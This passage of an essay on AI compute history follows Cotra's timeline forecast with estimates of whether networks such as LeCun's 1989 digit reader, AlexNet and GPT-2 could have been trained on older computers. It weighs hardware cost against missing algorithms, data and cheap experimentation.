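Faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important, as the dates now span 12 years instead of 32. This helps explain why Alexander could call the difference between horizons minor. But the right-hand column assumes growth that cannot last. If a training run costs $1 billion now and spending grows 3.5-fold a year, it would reach Cotra's cap of 1 percent of American output, about $300 billion, in less than five years. Spending could then rise only as fast as the economy. If the gains from algorithms depend on larger training runs, those gains would slow too, and the dates for the higher anchors could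 be many years later.

In Cotra's forecast, a horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for each lesson during training. Alexander confused this with the length of the tasks a trained model can do when he thought that current AI had already ruled out the shortest horizons, because models can do tasks that take people hours. Language models get a lesson from every token, several times per subjective second, so their success at these tasks supports the short-horizon anchor more than it counts against it, although the reinforcement learning that follows this training uses longer lessons.

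Existing models also use much less computing than the neural network anchors require. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to process three or four words. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 2,300 times as much computing in a second. If a model of roughly this size became transformative, matching the brain's computing speed would have been unnecessary. But if the remaining abilities need a far larger network, Cotra's estimate could still be about right.

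Even the arrival of transformative AI would not show directly whether Cotra's estimate was right, because she stated the compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. A direct test would train a model with those algorithms and the full amount of compute. Colossus 2, at 40 percent of its peak speed, would need more than 50,000 years to perform 10^33 FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement. Researchers will have to infer the requirement from the compute actually used and an estimate of how much algorithms have improved, the quantity Cotra got most wrong.

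## Could modern AI have been built on older computers?

Cotra had to guess how much computing a future system would need. For existing systems, researchers can estimate this fairly well and then ask how early they could have been built. Some have trained old networks on new computers to see what had limited them. Others have calculated how well a new model would have run on an old computer, and a few hobbyists have actually run one. Hippke's chess tests did this with a hand-written program and found that the software was about ten years behind the hardware. A neural network is a harder case because it has to be trained before it can be run.

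### A digit reader from 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), described a small neural network, with 9,760 parameters, that read handwritten digits. They trained it with backpropagation, which developers still use. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop.

In 1989, training the network took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which went through 7,291 images 23 times. The laptop finished in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast, using only its ordinary processor. An A100, a GPU made for data centers, was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to make full use of the GPU's parallel circuits.

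Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16 × 16 pixels. He then added newer methods one after another, and separately tried the old methods on more images.

| Version | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| Original paper, 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% |
| Copy with a newer measure of error to train on | 4.38% |
| Also with AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's corrections | 3.59% |
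| Also with copies of the images shifted by up to a pixel | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout and simpler artificial neurons | 1.59% |
| Copy with old methods and 50,000 images | 2.74% |
| Newer methods and 50,000 images | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on a few features. Together, the newer methods removed about 60 percent of the copy's errors without a larger network or any new images. They would have lengthened the training in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, which the group could presumably have managed on the computer it already had.

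The gain from more data also depended on more computing. Karpathy's program went through the 50,000 images 100 times, for a total of 5 million presentations instead of 168,000. That would have taken the Sun workstation about 90 days. Karpathy also knew which ideas to try, and could discard a failure within minutes. One failure was a miniature vision transformer, a newer design that did worse than the 1989 one at this size. He thought a time traveler to 1989 would eventually have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

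How old a computer could have trained the original network? It does about 64,000 multiplications per image, each with an addition, and training takes three times as much work as running:

64,000 × 2 × 3 × 168,000 presentations = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP

At three instructions per FLOP, a KL10, the 1975 model of the PDP-10, would have taken about 30 hours, and the KA10 of 1967 six days. These times assume efficient machine code and no other users. Moravec expected a high-level language to run ten times slower, which would have raised the KL10's time to less than two weeks, long but not absurd for a shared machine.

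So a laboratory could have trained this network 14 years earlier, if it had known what to train. According to MIT FutureTech, researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation several times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. But the 1989 group also had to find a design that worked, which took many training runs that never appeared in the paper.

### AlexNet and the labeled photographs

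Most computer vision researchers adopted neural networks because of AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained at the University of Toronto in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how it learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labeled examples. In that year's ImageNet competition, its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

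Like the 1989 digit reader, AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. Backpropagation also dated from the 1980s. The simpler neurons and dropout were only a few years old, and others had already tried shifting images and running similar networks in parallel columns. The Toronto group's main additions were a very fast GPU program and a way of splitting the network across two graphics cards, because the network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card.

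Some of these ideas mattered because they reduced the computing needed. Networks with the simpler neurons trained several times faster, and the group wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. The training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which were made for video games. If the cards ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, the training took about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, seven million times as much as training the digit reader. The Sun workstation, at the speed it achieved in 1989, would have needed 57,000 years.

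In 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the deep networks of the 1980s had "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The data and the computing power did not become available at the same time.

In 2005, IBM was selling BlueGene/L, a supercomputer made of identical racks. *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira, 2005) lists single racks at MIT, Boston University and the University of Edinburgh. Each rack had a peak speed of 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at 30 percent of peak it could have trained AlexNet in about three days. Spreading such a network over a thousand slow processors would have been awkward, but even at 3 percent of peak the training would have taken about a month.

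None of these universities had enough labeled photographs to train a network with 60 million parameters. Until shortly before AlexNet, labeled collections held tens of thousands of images. ImageNet, which supplied AlexNet's examples, grew to about 15 million. Its makers gathered the images from the web and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that in 2007 a mentor warned Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, that she had taken the idea "way too far". Many of her colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the time would benefit from so many images.

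Sufficient hardware for AlexNet therefore existed before the data did, but in 2005 it was expensive. The largest BlueGene/L cost $290 million for 64 racks, an average of about $4.5 million per rack, while the Toronto group's two cards cost around $600.

### The price of a frontier model in 1946 and 2012

MIT FutureTech asks what a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost on earlier computers, ignoring the missing algorithms and data. For ENIAC, it assumes that the machine cost $487,000, ran for nine years without a pause at 500 FLOP/s, and used 150 kilowatts at two cents per kilowatt-hour:

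purchase and electricity: $487,000 + $237,000 = $724,000

work done in nine years: 500 FLOP/s × 2.84 × 10^8 seconds = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP

cost of 10^26 FLOP: $5 × 10^20, or about $9 × 10^21 in 2026 dollars

It treats Titan, an American supercomputer from 2012, the same way, but assumes that Titan achieved 25 percent of its peak speed. The 2026 price is the cost of renting H100 chips at $1.50 an hour.

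| Computer | Cost of 10^26 FLOP, 2026 dollars | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | $9 × 10^21 | |
| Titan, 2012 | $12 billion | 7 × 10^11 |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | $105 million | 114 |

These costs follow from the stated assumptions, but the post compares them incorrectly. It gives the first fall as 719 trillion-fold, when it should be 719 billion-fold. This mistake carries over into its other comparisons. For example, the post gives the fall before 2012 as 6 trillion times as large as the fall since, when it should be 6 billion times.

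The post also compares the gain in hardware efficiency with the growth of investment, which it puts at 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterward. It concludes that efficiency grew almost 2,000 times as much as investment between 1946 and 2012. With the correct fall in cost, the ratio is only 1.7, which would seem to ruin the argument that cheaper hardware was the main factor before 2012.

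However, the investment rates look like rates for training compute. The 21-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found before 2010 is 1.5-fold growth a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.1-fold growth for the compute budgets of notable models. Fogelson also co-wrote the MIT FutureTech post. Training compute grows when hardware gets cheaper as well as when people spend more. With the hardware gain divided out, spending on a training run hardly grew before 2012, then grew several millionfold. On this reading, the post's conclusion is right despite its wrong figures.

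The ENIAC figure includes only arithmetic, so it is best treated as an illustration. ENIAC's electronic memory held twenty numbers, so storing a trillion parameters would have taken 50 billion ENIACs.

The Titan figure also covers only the cost of the share of Titan's working life that the model would use. One Titan would have taken about 470 years. Finishing in three months would have required nearly 1,900 Titans, at a purchase price of about $180 billion, and the buyer would have needed other work for them afterward to use up the rest of their working lives.

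Graphics cards would have been far cheaper. Epoch AI built a simulator of large training runs and used it to find the largest run possible, regardless of cost, on GTX 580s, the cards used to train AlexNet. When a developer adds cards, each gets a smaller share of the work and spends more of its time exchanging results. Epoch AI limited runs to three months and required the cards to keep at least 80 percent of their best sustainable efficiency. The largest run within those limits used 10^26 FLOP on about 16 million cards.

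The simulator makes 1,024 copies of the model, each learning from different text, divides each copy into 32 groups of layers, and splits each group's work among 512 cards. Epoch AI had to guess several of the delays in the system. At around $300 each, the cards would have cost about $5 billion, excluding the servers, the network and the buildings. NVIDIA rated the card at 244 watts, so 16 million would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, three times as much as the computing hardware at Colossus 2.

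By the Chinchilla rule, the same run would have needed 18 trillion tokens of text, more than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Nobody in 2012 had a training set that large or a transformer to train on it. The simulation does show that a rich country could have bought the hardware for a GPT-4-sized run about a decade before GPT-4. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the chips used to train GPT-4 cost around $400 million.

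### GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2005

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was the first language model to impress many people outside the field. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight estimated that training it took 10^21 FLOP and calculated that the largest BlueGene/L supercomputer, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, could have done the training in 41 days.

The estimate of 10^21 FLOP is a round number chosen from figures between 1.9 × 10^20 and 2.5 × 10^21. It is supported by a later source, Willison (2026), which quotes Karpathy's account that OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Google rated each chip at 123 trillion operations a second, so at 40 percent of that speed the 32 chips would have done 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

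Dynomight's figure for the computer is more generous. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) lists BlueGene/L at 280.6 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations and is well suited to supercomputers. That is 78 percent of the machine's peak speed of 360 trillion FLOP/s, while large training runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent of peak.

| Assumption | FLOP | Days on BlueGene/L |
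|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed, as Dynomight assumed | 10^21 | 41 |
| 40 percent of peak | 10^21 | 80 |
| 30 percent of peak | 10^21 | 107 |
| 30 percent of peak, highest estimate for GPT-2 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 268 |
| 30 percent of peak, methods of January 2026 | 4 × 10^19 | 4 |

The last row comes from Karpathy's own work. By January 2026 he could spend 3.04 hours and about $73 training a model on eight H100s that scored slightly higher than GPT-2. OpenAI's original GPT-2 run had cost about $43,000. At 40 to 50 percent of the chips' peak speed, his run used roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of what OpenAI's used. Some of the saving comes from better training text, though, which nobody in 2005 would have had.

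BlueGene/L had enough memory for GPT-2, but its 32 terabytes were divided among 65,536 nodes with 512 megabytes each. IBM listed the small memory per node as a weakness. With the usual training method, each of GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters needs about 16 bytes to store the parameter, its latest correction and two running averages. That makes 24 gigabytes, so programmers would have had to spread each copy of the model over at least 48 nodes, and more to leave room for intermediate results.

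The connections between nodes were slow by today's standards, at 175 megabytes a second in each direction. If 128 nodes shared each copy of the model, each node would have had to exchange about 47 megabytes of corrections after every training step with the nodes that held the same part of other copies. That would have taken roughly half a second on a single link, while the arithmetic for a batch of half a million tokens would have taken about 44 seconds. The nodes sharing a copy would also have exchanged results at every layer, and that traffic is harder to estimate. Memory would have made the programming difficult but probably not impossible.

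A reader of Dynomight's post asked about GPT-2's training text. The model learned from 40 gigabytes of it, taken from more than 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted up. Even the web of 2000 had more than enough text, and the disk space to store 40 gigabytes would have cost about $40 in 2004. OpenAI's method of choosing pages was not available before Reddit opened in 2005, but a search company could have chosen them by counting the links to each page. IBM's 1992 text collection, at 3.4 gigabytes, would have been too small.

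According to Dynomight, nobody did this because the methods did not exist and the Livermore laboratory focuses on nuclear weapons rather than AI. But Moreira's list also includes 20 racks at IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights, where Jelinek's group had developed its speech recognizer. At 30 percent of peak, those racks would have trained GPT-2 in just under a year, or in two weeks with the methods of 2026. IBM had the computer and a long history with language models, but nobody there had a reason to use the machine for a year on this.

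### Language models on old computers

A modern kind of language model can run on a personal computer from the 1990s. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports tests on a Pentium II with 128 megabytes of memory. A model with 260,000 parameters generated 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million generated about one a second. EXO Labs estimated that a billion-parameter model would generate 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token, based on a test of a part that fitted into memory and on the speed of the disk.

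These small models write simple children's stories. They learned from stories that much larger models had generated, so even their training text depended on modern hardware.

The demonstration covers only running a model, and the speeds suggest what training would have involved. Writing one token a second with 15 million parameters takes about 30 million FLOP/s. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, training the same model would take:

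6 × 15 million × 300 million = 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP

The Pentium II would have needed 28 years, though a hundred of them could in principle have finished in under four months. The 260,000-parameter model would have taken one machine about five days. Better code might have made all of this several times faster.

A hobbyist, dbrll, has trained a transformer on an even older machine, a PDP-11/34A minicomputer from the 1970s. *ATTN/11*, dbrll's account of the project, says that the transformer has 1,216 parameters and learned to reverse a list of eight digits. Training took five and a half minutes and used 19 kilobytes of memory. dbrll only estimated that training it on an IBM computer from the 1960s might take a week, although Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) says that this was done.

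The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken six and a half hours to train. Hand-tuning the size of each layer's corrections cut that to two and a half hours, and rewriting the program in machine-level code with whole-number arithmetic shortened it further. So nothing about the transformer prevents a 1970s computer from training one. But dbrll knew that the design would work and tested it on a modern computer before writing the final program. A researcher in 1975 would have had a machine that reversed lists of digits, which any programmer could have done in a few lines of code, and no sign that the same design could learn to write.

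### Hardware, ideas and cheap experiments

MIT FutureTech attributes the long wait for modern AI to expensive hardware. This is clearly right for frontier models until about 2012, because no economy could have paid for one. Hardware cost explains less of the delay for smaller systems. Computers sufficient to train the digit reader existed by 1975, 14 years before it appeared. Computers sufficient to train AlexNet and GPT-2 existed by 2005, 7 years before AlexNet appeared and 14 years before GPT-2 did.

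These delays were partly due to ideas that did not exist yet. Before the transformer, the usual network for language was the LSTM, a 1990s design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of both kinds and extrapolated from the results. They estimate that, at 2017 compute levels, an LSTM needs about 77 times as much computation as a modern transformer to predict text equally well. If the same gap applied to GPT-2, IBM's BlueGene/L, as it stood in 2005, would have needed 17 to 23 years to train an LSTM that matched it.

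Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage was smaller at easier targets, which would have made it hard to recognize on older machines. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested, such as different neurons or ways of marking word order, helped about equally at every size and together reduced the computation needed by less than tenfold. The 77-fold figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, so it could be far off, but the gap did widen within their experiments.

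Those experiments start at about 10^16 FLOP. The Pentium II would have needed ten years for one run of that size, while a single GTX 580 would have needed about six hours. A researcher in the 1990s who had thought of the transformer could have tested it only at sizes where it offered little benefit, and might reasonably have dropped it.

This favors Dynomight's explanation that people need cheap experiments before anyone will pay for expensive ones. Cheaper computing let more people try more ideas, and a few promising results attracted researchers and money for larger experiments. Dynomight contrasts this with the moon landing. In 1961 engineers understood the physics and could plan how to reach the goal, but in 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models, what that would cost or how good they could become.

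Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes Peter Norvig's account of a visit by Hinton to Berkeley in about 1981. Norvig, later one of the three Google researchers who argued for simple models and more data, built a neural network with his fellow students. It learned some toy problems, but on the first real one it ran all night and another day without settling on an answer, so they gave up and went back to programs based on hand-written knowledge. Norvig supposes that a modern computer would have finished in five seconds. He can't know this, since the program might have had a mistake, but such a short run would have let the students look for the mistake and try again.

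Prices support the same conclusion. Training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would have used up $13 million to $17 million of the machine's purchase price, assuming a five-year working life. OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019, which a small team could spend on an idea that might fail. AlexNet needed two gaming cards. If the ability to train a system were enough, the owners of the largest computers should have built these systems first. Instead, fairly small groups built both, and they could afford to fail.

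Two cases are thin evidence, especially when chosen because they succeeded. Being able to run experiments cheaply also doesn't explain everything. Shifting the training images by a pixel removed more errors than any other single change Karpathy made, and it would have taken LeCun's group a few extra days in 1989. McCarthy believed that better programs could get much more from existing computers, and he was right about that network. The scarcity of photographs online and researchers' doubts that more of them would help delayed ImageNet more than the price of computing did.

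Even if researchers had known today's methods in advance, they could have built GPT-2 at most about two decades earlier. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997, running at 40 percent of its full speed, would have needed about two years to follow Karpathy's 2026 recipe and more than fifty years to repeat OpenAI's original run. A Cray 2, one of the fastest computers of the mid-1980s, did about a billion operations a second and would have needed about 3,000 years even for the 2026 recipe.
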